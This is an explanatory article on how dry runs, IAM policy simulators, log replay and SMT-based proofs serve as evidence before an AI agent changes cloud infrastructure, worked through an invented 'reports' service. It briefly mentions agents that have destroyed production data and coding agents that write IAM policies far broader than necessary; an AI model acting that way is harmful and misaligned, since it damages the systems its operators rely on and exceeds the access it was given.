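# Dry runs, permission simulators and network-reachability analysis as evidence before an AI agent changes production systems

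## What is a preview of a change, and what question does it answer?

A preview of a change is a check that reports what the change would do without making it. Engineers have long run previews before changing production systems, the live infrastructure that users depend on. A preview can check whether permission rules would allow a request, whether a cluster of servers would accept a new configuration, or whether a network packet could travel from one machine to another. AI agents now make such changes too, and previews have become part of the evidence that an agent, or the person supervising it, uses to decide whether to go ahead.

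An AI agent in this setting is a language model that repeatedly reads the state of a system, chooses an action, calls a software tool to carry it out and reads the result. What it can do depends on its tools. On 6 May 2026, the cloud computing provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) made its MCP Server generally available. The server is named after the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. According to AWS (2026), one tool on the server executes any of more than 15,000 AWS operations with the user's own credentials.

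Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent can run almost any Azure command, but it refuses deletions and anything that touches the store of secret keys. In a hypothetical incident described by Microsoft, an alert reports high memory use on a service at 3:47 a.m. The agent finds that memory use has been rising for two hours and is now at 94%. It sees no recent release, finds a note that a restart helped last time, and proposes a restart. It waits for a person's approval in Review mode but restarts the service immediately in Autonomous mode. After the restart, memory use falls to 42% and the agent closes the incident.

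The approval step in Review mode is a simple *gate*, a component outside the agent that decides whether a proposed change may go ahead. AWS's own operations agent also has one. Its permission document, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), covers "operator-approved mutations" of customers' resources. AWS promises that the agent checks each action for safety before running it and confirms afterwards that the issue is gone.

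### How a request becomes a change

*Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) describes four routes an agent can take to manage cloud infrastructure: code libraries, typed commands, a web portal, and *infrastructure as code*, in which files describe the infrastructure and a tool works out and makes the needed changes. All four routes lead to requests to the cloud provider's API (application programming interface), the set of requests that one program may send to another.

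A request to start virtual servers can fit on one line. An example in *Query requests for Amazon EC2*, AWS's reference for its virtual server rental service, contains the service's address, the name of the action (`RunInstances`), parameters such as how many servers to start and from which disk image, a version date, and a signature that proves who sent it.

To carry out that one line and start a single server, AWS has to find a physical machine with spare capacity, allocate a network interface, prepare a disk, generate credentials and add the firewall rules, among other steps listed in its *Control planes and data planes*. The *control plane* does this work by storing and changing configuration. AWS says it also has to deliver each change to every place where the change takes effect. The *data plane* carries the traffic and does the work that the configuration describes, such as running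 the server and reading and writing to its disk. AWS deliberately keeps the data plane simpler and expects fewer failures there. Most previews examine configuration, but users mostly notice the data plane.

**Permissions.** Identity and access management (IAM) is the set of rules that determine which identities may take which actions on which resources. An identity can be a person, an application or a *role*, which a program takes on temporarily. AWS checks each request's identity, action, resource and circumstances, such as the time and the sender's network address, against the policies that apply. According to AWS's *How IAM works*, requests are denied by default. An explicit "allow" in a policy permits a request, but an explicit "deny" in any applicable policy overrides it. If the organisation has set outer limits, those must allow the request too.

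A permission therefore depends on several documents, and reading one of them is not enough. In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) describes testing AWS's agent three days after it gained the power to make changes. Takayama deleted a firewall rule so that connections to a test database failed. The agent investigated and produced a repair plan, but could not carry it out. Its role allowed the necessary action, but the agent also acts under a second, temporary policy, which can include only actions on a list that AWS maintains, and this action was not on the list. A check of the role's policy alone would have returned "allowed".

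Kubernetes is an open-source system for running programs across a group of machines, called a *cluster*. It runs programs in units called *pods*, and identical pods are called *replicas*. Each program starts from an *image*, a package that holds the program and what it needs to run. Operators normally send the cluster's API server an object, such as a *Deployment*, that describes the result they want, including which image to run and how many replicas. The server checks the sender's authority and puts the request through *admission*, where the cluster may alter or reject it, before storing the object. Programs called *controllers* then keep working to make the cluster match the stored configuration. The Kubernetes page *Controllers* compares them to a thermostat, which switches the heating on and off to bring a room towards the set temperature. A cluster can change at any moment and may never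 reach a stable state.

A virtual network does in software what cables, routers and firewalls do in an office building. Route tables determine where a packet goes next. *Security groups*, AWS's lists of permitted traffic, determine what may enter and leave a server or database. A typical rule names a protocol, such as TCP, and a port, the number that directs traffic to a particular program on a machine. *Reachability* is whether the configuration allows a given kind of packet to travel from one point to another. It depends on routes, security groups at both ends and several other controls. With so many controls, AWS acknowledges, "it is not unusual to have unintended configuration".

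### How a preview can be wrong

The *fidelity* of a preview is how closely its answer matches what happens when someone makes the change. A preview can err by passing a harmful or failing change (a *missed failure*) or by flagging or blocking a harmless one (a *false alarm*).

Some previews miss failures because they give the wrong result for what they are designed to check. AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator* describes a tool that evaluates a request against permission policies without sending it. The simulator does not support resource control policies, which an organisation can use to limit permissions, so it can return "allowed" for a request that the live system would deny.

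In other cases, the preview is correct but the change can still fail. EC2 accepts an optional `DryRun` parameter, which checks only whether the sender has the required permissions. A sender who has them gets a correct, positive answer, but the real request can fail a moment later if the control plane finds no physical machine with room for the server. A more accurate model of the permission rules would prevent the simulator's error, but not a failure caused by a shortage of machines.

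The name of that parameter can mislead, because systems stop their dry runs at very different points. A *dry run* is a preview in which the real system processes the request but stops before saving or carrying it out. EC2 stops after the permission check. Kubernetes, given the setting `dryRun=All`, runs every stage as normal except the final storage, and returns the object it would have stored. An agent therefore learns much more from a successful dry run in Kubernetes than from one in EC2. However, Kubernetes fails the dry run, even for a harmless change, if the real request would trigger an add-on admission check that has side effects and no dry-run mode.

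### The chain of questions behind a change

Whether a change will turn out well depends on the answers to a series of questions, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the next.

| Question | Preview that tests it | What the preview leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the request permitted? | IAM policy simulator; EC2's `DryRun` | Everything after permission |
| Will the system accept it? | Kubernetes server-side dry run | What the controllers do after storage |
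| Will the system reach the requested state? | Only in part: an infrastructure-as-code plan lists the intended steps | Whether the steps succeed |
| Can the parts communicate? | Reachability analyser | Whether the program at the far end responds |
| Does the service still work? | None of these; it takes a running copy, or the change itself | Differences between the copy and production |
| Was this the right change at all? | None | The purpose of the change |

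The policy simulator tests only permissions and returns either allowed or denied for each action. AWS recommends checking policies against the live environment afterwards, because the results there can differ from the simulator's.

A Kubernetes dry run checks whether the cluster would accept a change and whether the requester has permission inside the cluster to make it, since a dry run needs the same authorisation as the real request. Giving an agent the right to rehearse a change this way therefore also gives it the right to make the change, so any restriction on the real request has to come from something other than that authorisation.

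Previews provide the least evidence on the third question. Controllers act only on stored objects, and a dry run never stores one. Infrastructure-as-code tools such as Terraform can print a plan of the steps they would take. This helps a reviewer notice, for example, that a small edit would destroy a server and build a new one, but a plan to create six servers is weak evidence that six servers will start.

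AWS's Reachability Analyzer checks whether a network configuration allows traffic between two points. The user names a source, a destination, a protocol and a port, and the tool builds a model of the configuration and searches it for a path. *What is Reachability Analyzer?* explains that the result gives the route hop by hop if a path exists, and identifies the blocking component if none does. *How Reachability Analyzer works* states that the tool does not send packets or analyse the data plane. A crashed database therefore still counts as reachable if the configuration allows a path to it.

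The questions are in this order partly for convenience. A program that cannot contact its database may never report itself ready, so a network fault can appear as a failure to reach the requested state.

The last question differs from the others because the configuration doesn't contain the answer. In Microsoft's example of a restart at 3:47, the agent had permission, Azure accepted the command, the service came back and memory use fell by more than half. But memory use had been climbing for two hours with no new release, and a restart had cured a similar problem before. That pattern looks like a memory leak, in which a program fails to release memory it no longer needs, and if so the restart only delayed the problem. Restarting may still have been the right thing to do at that hour of the night. A preview couldn't have shown whether it was, because that depends on what the company wanted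 from the repair.

### Why agents need previews more than careful operators do

Careful engineers run previews too, but they have other protections, including working slowly. Microsoft estimates that after a five-minute investigation, an engineer needs another ten minutes to find the right screen, confirm the resource, make the fix and check it. Microsoft presents this time as waste, and most of it is, but it also gives people a chance to notice that they have the wrong server open. An agent in Autonomous mode skips this delay. AWS's server has a tool that lets an agent write a short script to chain many API calls in one round trip, so later calls can use a mistaken early result before the model or a person has checked it.

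The evidence on volume is weaker. TechRadar's *‘We're building the foundation for the agentic era’* (2026) reports that AWS chief executive Matt Garman called agents "the new super users of our services" at the company's conference in December 2026. According to inside-it.ch's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*, he also said that many firms still have people approve agents' actions one at a time, which limits what the firms get out of them. Garman was introducing products that address this problem, and the traffic he described was mostly data queries, which change nothing. Still, Microsoft recommends human approval for production systems, and an approver with a long queue probably relies on whatever summary comes with each request, which will often be a preview.

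An agent also needs knowledge of the local system. AWS says that without current documentation, coding agents rely on training data that may be months old, and that they write IAM policies "far broader than necessary". Yang and colleagues saw a related problem when they tested four prototype agents on Azure virtual machines. The agent that worked through the web portal succeeded in a third of its trials at creating machines and two thirds at updating existing ones, a difference they attributed partly to the portal displaying the current settings. The agent that used Terraform had a complete record of the current state, but the record did not fit into the model's input, and the agent succeeded in a third of the updates. These agents used GPT-4-era models, so the success rates are out of date. Agents still depend on what the model has in its input, although larger inputs make this easier to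 manage.

However, an agent can sometimes find information that the staff have missed. In a testimonial on an AWS sales page, Western Governors University reports that the AWS agent traced a disruption to one function's configuration in 28 minutes, compared with an estimated two hours by hand, using internal documentation that the staff had not discovered. Although the source is promotional, the account is easy to believe, because an agent can search far more documents than an engineer on call has time to read. But it cannot find facts that nobody wrote down, such as that a usually idle server runs the payroll once a month.

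Previews make up for part of this. They work from the policies, the cluster or the network configuration as recorded, while an agent without a preview might rely on its general idea of how such systems look. Agents have already destroyed production data, so a preview is worth having even when it answers only one of the six questions.

### The "reports" service

An invented case makes the differences between previews easier to follow. A company has a service called "reports". It runs as three replicas in a Kubernetes cluster on AWS, uses an IAM role of its own when it calls other AWS services, and contacts its database over a virtual network. An agent with access to all of this proposes three changes:

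- **(a)** Let the service's role read a storage bucket, which is a named container for files in S3, AWS's storage service. This is a change to IAM policy.
- **(b)** Deploy a new image of the service and go from 3 to 6 replicas. This is a change to the Deployment object in Kubernetes.
- **(c)** Open TCP port 5432, the usual port for the database program PostgreSQL, from the service to its database. This is a change to security group rules.

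## How does an IAM policy simulator decide whether a request would be allowed?

An IAM policy simulator uses logic close to the live system's, but it evaluates fewer of the policies, and whoever runs it has to supply most of the request's context.

### How AWS decides on a real request

An IAM policy consists of one or more statements. Each statement has an effect (allow or deny), a list of actions, the resources it covers and, optionally, conditions. Change (a), which lets the "reports" service read files from a storage bucket, needs only one statement:

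```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "s3:GetObject",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::reports-archive/*"
  }]
}
```

`s3:GetObject` is the action of reading an object, S3's name for a stored file. The `Resource` line identifies the bucket by its Amazon Resource Name (ARN), and the asterisk covers every object in that bucket.

When the service tries to read a file, AWS considers this statement along with many others. AWS (2025) describes the evaluation in this order:

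1. **Explicit deny.** AWS searches all the policies that apply to the request for a matching deny statement. If it finds one, it refuses the request.
2. **Resource control policies (RCPs).** An organisation uses these to limit what anyone can do to the resources in its accounts, the units into which AWS divides a customer's resources and users. AWS automatically attaches an RCP that allows everything and that nobody can detach, so in practice RCPs block requests only through deny statements.
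3. **Service control policies (SCPs).** These limit what the identities in the organisation's accounts can do. If SCPs apply and do not allow the action, AWS refuses the request.
4. **Resource policies.** A resource such as a bucket can have its own policy, which names the identities that may use it.
5. **Identity policies.** These belong to the user or role that sends the request. The statement for change (a) is an example.
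6. **Permissions boundary.** An administrator can set a boundary on a user or role to cap what its identity policies can grant. The boundary grants nothing itself.
7. **Session policy.** A program that takes on a role receives temporary credentials, and a session policy can limit them further.

When no policy either denies or allows a request, AWS refuses it by default and calls this an *implicit deny*. Adding an allow statement to the right policy removes an implicit deny but not an explicit one.

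Resource policies complicate this order. Within one account, an allow in either the resource policy or the identity policy is normally enough. Encryption keys are an exception, because the key's own policy must permit access. If the identity and the resource belong to different accounts, both policies must allow the request.

Permissions boundaries have exceptions too. In an example in AWS's *SimulateCustomPolicy*, a user called Mateo has an identity policy and a boundary that cover only IAM actions. An S3 bucket's policy names Mateo and lets him write files to the bucket, so the result is "allowed" despite the boundary. If Mateo were a role, the boundary would block the same request. An agent reasoning from the policy text could easily miss this difference, which is a good reason to run a simulator instead.

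### How the simulator applies the rules

The simulator has two modes. In Principal mode (*principal* is AWS's word for the identity that sends a request), it collects the policies of an existing user, group or role, and the caller can add draft policies as though they were attached. In Custom mode, the caller supplies the policies as text. Neither mode changes anything in the account.

The caller also lists the actions and resources to test. The resources do not have to exist, so the simulator can return "allowed" for a bucket name the agent has misspelt if the policy contains the same mistake.

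The simulator needs more information to evaluate a policy's conditions, which can, for example, allow an action only from certain network addresses or deny it outside one region. Each condition refers to a *condition key*, a named piece of information about the request. AWS lists nine keys that the simulator fills in automatically, all about the identity and its organisation, and the caller has to supply the rest.

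If the caller leaves out the value of a context key, the simulator returns an implicit deny and lists the missing key, according to AWS's *How to simulate policies*. For security reasons, it does not list a key that appears only in a service control policy (SCP). An agent can therefore see a denial for a request that would be allowed, without learning which value it left out.

For each action and resource, the simulator returns "allowed", an implicit deny or an explicit deny. It usually identifies the statements behind the result, but removing the reported obstacle may only reveal another. Classmethod's *I Tried Out "PolicyExclusionList," a New Feature of IAM Policy Simulator* (2026) demonstrates this with a user who had general read access but was blocked from reading from S3 by both an explicit deny and a permissions boundary that omitted the action. The simulator first returned an explicit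 deny. When the tester excluded the deny statement from the simulation, the simulator returned an implicit deny and listed no matching statements. It returned "allowed" only after the tester also excluded the boundary.

For change (a), the agent selects the role of the "reports" service in Principal mode, adds the draft policy and simulates `s3:GetObject` on one file in the bucket. The result is "allowed" with the draft and an implicit deny when the agent repeats the simulation without it. These results are good evidence that the new statement grants the intended access and that nothing else in the simulated policies already granted it.

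To do this, the agent needs only permission to run simulations, not access to the bucket or the power to change policies. However, simulations can reveal what other identities in the account may do, so AWS recommends restricting that permission. An administrator can limit it to the one role the agent needs to test.

### Why the live read can fail after an "allowed"

If the agent attaches the policy and the service gets an "access denied" error when it tries to read a file minutes later, the simulator may have left out a type of rule, the agent may have supplied a wrong context value, or the read may need a second permission that the agent did not test.

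RCPs are the clearest example of a rule that the simulator leaves out. AWS (2024) introduced them in November 2024 with the example of an RCP that stops anyone outside an organisation from using its S3 buckets, whatever the policies of individual buckets permit. That rule would not affect the "reports" service, which belongs to the organisation. But the company could have another RCP that denies every role outside the finance team access to its archive buckets. The live system would apply that deny in the first step of its evaluation, but the simulator would not apply it at all.

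The simulator gives little warning that it does not evaluate RCPs. Its option for excluding policies accepts `rcp` as a policy type, but AWS's *simulate-principal-policy* states that the simulator ignores this value because RCPs "are not supported in this release". An agent could run one simulation with RCPs apparently included and another with them excluded, get the same result, and wrongly conclude that no RCP blocks the request. A live test on resources in an organisation's management account could also mislead the agent, because RCPs do not affect those resources.

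The network route can also affect whether a request is allowed. Many companies connect their virtual networks to S3 through a *VPC endpoint*, a private connection to an AWS service that can have its own policy. Because of that policy, the "reports" role might be able to read a file from one network but not from another. AWS warns that simulation results can differ from live behaviour where endpoint policies apply. Such a denial can also be hard to trace, because AWS notes that it may not appear in CloudTrail, the log of API calls, if the endpoint belongs to a different account.

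The simulator also does not accept session policies as input or a role session as the simulated caller, so it could not have included the temporary policy that blocked the repair in Takayama's test.

Even with every relevant policy, the simulator can give a misleading answer if a context value is wrong. Akaike (2026), in *IAM Policy Simulator has migrated to the IAM console with added features*, tested an SCP that denies every action outside AWS's Tokyo region. The simulator returned an explicit deny for `s3:GetObject` when the supplied region was in the US, and "allowed" when it was Tokyo. Both results are correct for the value supplied, but if an agent guesses Tokyo and the service actually uses a US bucket, the simulator will return "allowed" for a request that the SCP would deny.

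The caller can even supply a value that a real request would never contain. AWS services do not all support the same general condition keys, and for identity and resource policies the simulator does not check whether a service supports a given key. If a policy allows an action only when a key has a certain value, the simulation can succeed when the caller enters that value, but the real request will fail if the live service never provides the key.

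An agent can simulate too few actions to establish whether it could download an encrypted file. If the company encrypted its files with a key held in AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), downloading them also requires permission for `kms:Decrypt` on that key. The agent simulated only `s3:GetObject`, and the result was correct for that action. An engineer who writes as timkins666 points out that the simulator does not consider access to encryption keys when it tests an action on a file, and suggests testing the key separately.

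Adding `kms:Decrypt` to the simulation is worthwhile but may not show whether decryption would be allowed, because the key's own policy has to permit the access. The simulator's console can retrieve the policies of S3 buckets and a few other resource types, but not key policies. More generally, a simulation covers only the requests that someone listed. Looking for harmful requests that nobody listed requires other methods, such as replaying past access logs or proving a property of all possible requests.

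The error from the failed read can now help with the diagnosis. Since January 2026, live "access denied" errors have identified the exact policy behind an explicit deny, including organisation-level policies, if the request stays within one account or organisation. AWS (2026) made this change because earlier messages gave only the policy type, which was of limited use to customers with many policies of that type.

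### What the simulator covers since July 2026

AWS's pages contradict each other on whether the simulator evaluates conditions in SCPs. The current guide says it does. An older version on AWS's site for China says the simulator "doesn't evaluate SCPs that have any conditions", and the AWS support article *How do I use the IAM policy simulator to test IAM policies* describes the same limit. Akaike and Classmethod both date the update to 30 July 2026, when AWS also moved the simulator into the main IAM console.

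Before the update, a region restriction like the one in Akaike's test could block a live request that the simulator had allowed. This gap mattered more from September 2025, when AWS (2025) expanded support for conditions in SCPs. An agent that relies on older training data or finds one of the older pages will probably describe the old limit as if it still applied.

The update may not cover all SCP conditions. One sentence in the current guide mentions only conditions "in deny statements", while others refer to SCP conditions in general. An SCP with a condition on an allow statement is therefore worth checking live.

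| Part of the real decision | How the simulator treats it |
|---|---|
| Identity policies | Includes them, along with any drafts |
| Permissions boundary | Includes one at a time |
| SCPs | Includes them and their conditions, but hides their text |
| RCPs | Leaves them out |
| Resource policies | Includes one per simulation; AWS documents support for users but not roles |
| Session policies | Leaves them out |
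| VPC endpoint policies | Results can differ from the live system |
| Role chaining (using one role to take on another) | Results can differ from the live system |
| Context values | Fills in nine keys and takes the rest from the caller |

The restriction on resource policies is a problem for change (a), because the "reports" service uses a role and its bucket may well have a policy. When timkins666 tried to simulate a role together with a bucket policy, the simulator returned an error saying that the caller must be an IAM user. The engineer worked around this in Custom mode by supplying the role's policies, naming an invented user as the caller and entering the role's ARN as a context value. The simulator then gave the expected results. It returned an allow for reading a file, an implicit deny for writing one, and an explicit deny for deleting one because of a statement in the bucket policy.

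This workaround works if the bucket policy applies to everyone and uses a condition to pick out the role. For a policy that names the role directly, timkins666 suggests adding the invented user to a copy of the policy, but has not tried it. If the role has a permissions boundary, the simulator could then return "allowed" for the invented user when the live system would refuse the role. As in Mateo's case, a boundary does not limit what a bucket policy grants to a named user, but it does limit what the policy grants to a named role.

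However, the restriction may be narrower than AWS's documentation suggests. Akaike simulated requests from two roles with identical permissions to a bucket in a second account. The bucket's policy named only one of the roles, and the simulator allowed that role and returned an implicit deny for the other. Akaike ran this test through the API because the console has no field for the account that owns the bucket. The console treats the role and the bucket as belonging to the same account, where an allow from either one's policy is normally enough, so it can report a request as allowed when the bucket's owner never permitted it.

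### How EC2's `DryRun` differs

EC2's `DryRun` parameter avoids many of these mistakes because the live system checks the caller's permissions. According to AWS's *Identity-based policies for Amazon EC2*, the request returns `DryRunOperation` if the caller has permission and `UnauthorizedOperation` if not. Both responses are errors, so an agent that treats every error as a failure will misread `DryRunOperation`.

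A simulation can mislead an agent that supplies the wrong context, such as an incorrect tag value. Suppose a company lets an agent terminate servers except those with the tag `environment=production`, and the agent mistakes a production server for a test server. To simulate the termination, the agent has to supply the tag's value. If it enters `test`, the simulator returns "allowed", which seems to confirm the agent's mistake. In a dry run, the agent names the server and EC2 uses the server's actual tag, so the reply is `UnauthorizedOperation`. This makes a dry run considerably more useful when an agent may be wrong about which system it is working on.

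A dry run also has limits that the simulator does not. It tests only the policies in force, so someone has to attach a draft policy and allow a few minutes for it to take effect before testing it. AWS suggests attaching it to a test user and sending the dry run as that user. But the result then applies only to the test user, and a production role may have a permissions boundary or session policy that the test user lacks. Similarly, an agent that sends a dry run with its own credentials learns what the agent may do, which can differ from what the "reports" service may do.

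A positive reply from EC2 shows only that the caller has permission, not that the operation would succeed. KMS uses the same parameter name for a somewhat broader check. AWS's *Testing your permissions* explains that a KMS dry run checks both the caller's permissions and whether the request's parameters are correct. It works for `Decrypt`, so it can test the permission that the agent overlooked in change (a) if the call uses the service's role. These dry runs cost as much as real calls and count towards the same quota, so an agent that sends too many could cause KMS to reject real requests.

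For change (a), the simulator is the better tool before the policy is in place, and the agent should use it to check both `s3:GetObject` and `kms:Decrypt`. Once the policy is in place, the most informative test is to read one file using the service's own role and usual network route. Reading a file doesn't change it, and the request is subject to whatever RCP, endpoint policy and key policy actually apply. The result covers only that file, and other files in the bucket may use a different key.

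## Can past access logs or a formal proof show what a permission change will do?

A policy simulator needs someone to list the requests to test, but a replay takes them from the access logs and a formal proof covers every possible request.

### How Google Cloud replays old requests

In Google Cloud, an *allow policy* gives roles, which are bundles of permissions, to users and programs. Before saving a new version of a policy, an agent can find out how it would have affected past requests. Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* describes four steps:

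1. Fetch the access logs of the last 90 days for the relevant project or organisation.
2. Evaluate each logged request again under the current policies, including inherited ones.
3. Evaluate each request once more with the proposed policy in place.
4. List the requests for which the two results differ.

Step 2 is needed because someone may have changed other policies during those 90 days. Comparing with the requests' original results would then mix the effects of those changes with the effects of the new one.

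The simulator labels each difference as access revoked or access gained. If it can work out only one of the two results, it reports that access is "potentially" revoked or gained. If it can work out neither, it reports "unknown". The caller may lack permission to see what a role contains, read a policy, or see who belongs to a group. Extra permissions help in these cases, and Google recommends running simulations with a role that can read policies across the whole organisation. An agent with narrow credentials is safer in other respects but will get more unknown results. The other possible cause is a conditional binding, which is a line in the policy that grants a role only in certain circumstances, such as before a given date. Extra permissions don't help there because the simulator does not support conditions.

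Google Cloud's *Test role changes with Policy Simulator* includes a sample result in which one user would definitely lose one permission on a project and might lose two more. A separate error message lists eight more permissions that the change removes but that the simulator could not test because it does not support their resource types. An agent that counted only definite losses would misread this result as one lost permission, when the true number could be eleven.

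One of those eight permissions is for reading a stored file. The simulator supports storage buckets but not the objects in them, so it would help little with a Google version of change (a), which lets the "reports" service read files from a bucket. Its supported types cover only six services.

Google's documentation gives two different limits on how many log entries a simulation can use. According to the main documentation, the maximum is 5,000, and the simulation fails if the project or organisation has more than that for the 90 days. A program that makes one logged request a minute would pass this limit in three and a half days. However, the reference for the command-line tool, Google Cloud's *gcloud iam simulator replay-recent-access*, describes a replay of the most recent 1,000 entries. The same program would produce that many in under 17 hours, so an agent could mistake a clean result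 for 90 days of evidence. If the simulation failed instead, the agent would at least know that it had no evidence. It is safer to assume the lower figure until Google corrects one of the pages.

### A job that runs every 100 days

Suppose a company has a job on Google Cloud that makes an archive copy of a database every 100 days. It last ran on 1 January and will run again on 11 April. On 5 April, an agent tidying up permissions notices that the job's role looks unused and simulates removing it by replaying past access logs. The logs go back only to 5 January, so they contain no request from the job. The simulator prints "No access changes found in the replay", the agent removes the role, and the job fails six days later.

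The replay processed every request in its window correctly but missed a failure. If the agent had run it on 20 March, it would have shown the 1 January request, with its date, as revoked. For a job with this schedule, the replay misses the loss only if the agent runs it in the last ten days or so before the job's next run, when people have the least time to notice the mistake. For a yearly job, the replay would miss the loss about three quarters of the time.

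Request logs do not cover code that has never run. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026), a paper on excess permissions in cloud applications, raises this objection to methods that infer policies from such logs. A program that restores a database after a disaster may need permissions it has never used, and replaying the logs cannot distinguish these from permissions granted by mistake.

Google also documents losses of access that its simulator misses within the 90 days. A program can give another program a temporary credential that carries part of its own access. Removing a role from the first program then cuts off the second, but the simulator does not report this.

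*Deny policies*, which block access that an allow policy would grant, have their own simulator. According to Google Cloud, it checks only each identity's latest attempt to use each permission on each resource, and it reports only lost access. Its 90-day window can close as many as 15 days before the simulation, so it may miss a service that started running last week.

### Uber's replay system

Uber built a replay system after an accidental policy change on a gateway service prevented Uber Eats customers from modifying their orders. The company was already introducing policy changes one zone at a time, but Uber explains in *Adding Determinism and Safety to Uber IAM Policy Changes* (2025) that a badly configured rollback trigger or an unusual traffic pattern can still let a harmful policy spread everywhere.

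The system builds two authorisation engines, neither of which controls real traffic. One uses the current policies, and the other adds the proposed change. The system runs the same logged requests through both and reports the differences.

Uber's services exchange too many requests to replay them all, so its more detailed access logs store each combination of actor, action and resource only once. This helps Uber's system produce a report in about 30 seconds, while Google's simulator takes several minutes. But the entries omit times and frequencies, so a reviewer can't tell from them whether a service makes a call every second or made it once by mistake. Uber keeps 90 days of logs for access between whole services, but only 30 days for finer rules, such as those for a single function within a service. A job that runs every two months could therefore be missing from the logs for the finer rules.

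About 10% of the policy changes that Uber's employees make by hand remove access, and each of these automatically starts a simulation. The employee can wait for the report or submit the change without it. A reviewer can rerun the simulation in case other policy changes have made the first report out of date, and can also test several pending changes together.

To save space, Uber's system discards these detailed logs for services whose policies only automated tools change, because it was designed to check people's decisions. If a company copied this design and then let an agent manage a service's policies, the agent's replays could show no problems because they contained no requests.

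Uber gives no figures for how many outages the system has prevented or how often its reports are wrong. Its account is good evidence that replay is practical at a large scale, but not that the results are accurate. The system also does not yet support policies that depend on attributes looked up at request time. Uber plans to let service owners write tests that every policy change must pass, for example that an important caller never loses access. Such a test would protect the 100-day job if someone remembered to include the job.

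Replay is even weaker for changes that add access, because it can show new access only if someone tried to use it in the past and was denied. If no unauthorised employee had ever tried to delete a company database, replay would show no difference after a change that let every employee do so.

### How a solver finds access that nobody has used

Finding unused access means considering every possible request, and there are too many to test one at a time. A tool can instead translate a policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. It then passes the formula to an *SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver*, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist.

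Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe AWS's tool for this, Zelkova, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (2018). Their example is a folder of course files. Under one policy, students may read the exam, and teaching assistants may read both the exam and the answers. A second policy has two statements. The first allows everyone to read everything in the folder, and the second denies students the answers. If the second policy replaces the first, the formulas look like this in simplified form:

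```
old = action is getObject
      AND ( (who = students   AND file = Exam.pdf)
         OR (who = assistants AND file is Exam.pdf or Answer.pdf) )

new = action is getObject
      AND file matches cs240/*
      AND NOT (who = students AND file = Answer.pdf)

New access exists if some request satisfies:  new AND NOT old
```

The solver looks for values of `who`, `action` and `file` that satisfy the last line. One solution is a stranger reading `Answer.pdf`. The allow statement covers everyone, and the deny statement does not apply because the stranger is not a student. A student could presumably get the answers too by sending the request without signing in. Someone who tested only the obvious case, a signed-in student requesting the answers, would have seen a denial and concluded that the policy worked.

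The solver can also check the opposite formula, `old AND NOT new`. That formula has no solution, which proves that everyone who had access under the old policy keeps it.

Conditions also become part of the formula, and a proof can find mistakes in them that are hard to see in the text. In another example from Backes and colleagues, a policy lets anyone send messages to a queue if the source is a particular topic. The operator `ArnEquals` requires the request to name that topic as its source. With the prefix `ForAllValues:`, the condition checks the source only if the request names one. A request that names no source passes, so anyone can send messages to the queue. Tests with the right topic and a wrong topic would give the expected results with or without the prefix.

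In theory these problems can be extremely hard, because policies may contain wildcards that match any text. Some patterns make standard solvers run forever. Zelkova therefore runs several solvers at once, including one that AWS built for such patterns, and uses the first result. It answered 99% of a million randomly chosen policy questions within 160 milliseconds. Zelkova returns "unknown" if the solvers run out of time or the policy contains something it cannot handle. A gate should not count that result as a pass.

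### The checks in IAM Access Analyzer

AWS customers can run checks of this kind with IAM Access Analyzer. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* lists three, which test whether an updated policy allows anything the existing one does not, whether a policy grants access that the user specifies, and whether a resource's policy can make that resource public.

The check for new access takes two policy documents and returns PASS or FAIL. According to AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess*, a PASS means the updated policy allows no new access, but a FAIL means only that it "might" allow some, so false alarms are possible. In an example from AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, a policy lets users start and stop only the servers tagged with their own names. The new version lists the same two actions but omits the tag condition, and the check returns FAIL.

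The check would also return FAIL for change (a), because the change is meant to grant new access. It is more useful to compare the draft with a *reference policy*, which sets the most that a draft may allow. A person could write one that covers the role's existing access and reading files in `reports-archive`, and the agent's draft would then pass. If the agent had written `reports-*` as the bucket name, the draft would fail, because it would also cover a bucket called `reports-payroll`. The agent should not write the reference policy, because it might repeat its mistake in both documents.

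AWS's example reference policy is much looser. It rules out only one dangerous permission, which is passing certain sensitive roles to an AWS service. An automated pipeline compares each proposed policy with this reference and posts any failure as a comment for the reviewer.

### What each method catches

The new-access check can also look for lost access if the user swaps the two documents. With the new policy entered as the existing one and the old policy as the update, a PASS means that the new document still allows everything the old one did. Replay and proof then compare as follows:

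| Effect of the change | Replay | Proof, run in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Removes access that a service used yesterday | Reports the loss | Reports the loss |
| Removes access that a job last used 94 days ago | Reports nothing | Reports the loss |
| Removes access that nobody has ever used | Reports nothing | Reports the loss |
| Grants access that someone tried and failed to use last week | Reports the gain | Reports the gain |
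| Grants access that nobody has tried to use | Reports nothing | Reports the gain |

The table assumes that both tools support the policies and resources involved. Replay is better for finding what will break soon, because it identifies losses that affect recent users. Proof is better for finding new access that an attacker could abuse, but it gives the same result for the 100-day job and for a permission that nobody has ever used. An agent that stopped at every reported loss would never remove anything.

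Neither past access logs nor a formal proof shows whether anybody needs the access. A service may have used a permission yesterday because of a bug, and a disaster-recovery program may need one that it has never used. That information has to come from people or from records of what each program is for. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal Amazon tool that uses such information. Before Amazon changes the service control policies that limit its own accounts, the tool checks that the new version allows nothing forbidden and still permits what the applications need.

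### What a proof assumes

A proof applies to a model of the policy system, and that model can be incomplete. The new-access check compares two documents, but live permissions depend on several. Suppose the "reports" role has a policy that explicitly denies deleting files from its bucket, while the bucket's own policy allows every role in the account to delete them. If an agent removes the deny statement, the role can delete files, because the bucket's policy is enough on its own. A comparison using the formula in Backes and colleagues would find no new access, because the role's policy didn't grant deletion before or after the change. The agent can catch this by simulating the deletion with both policies included.

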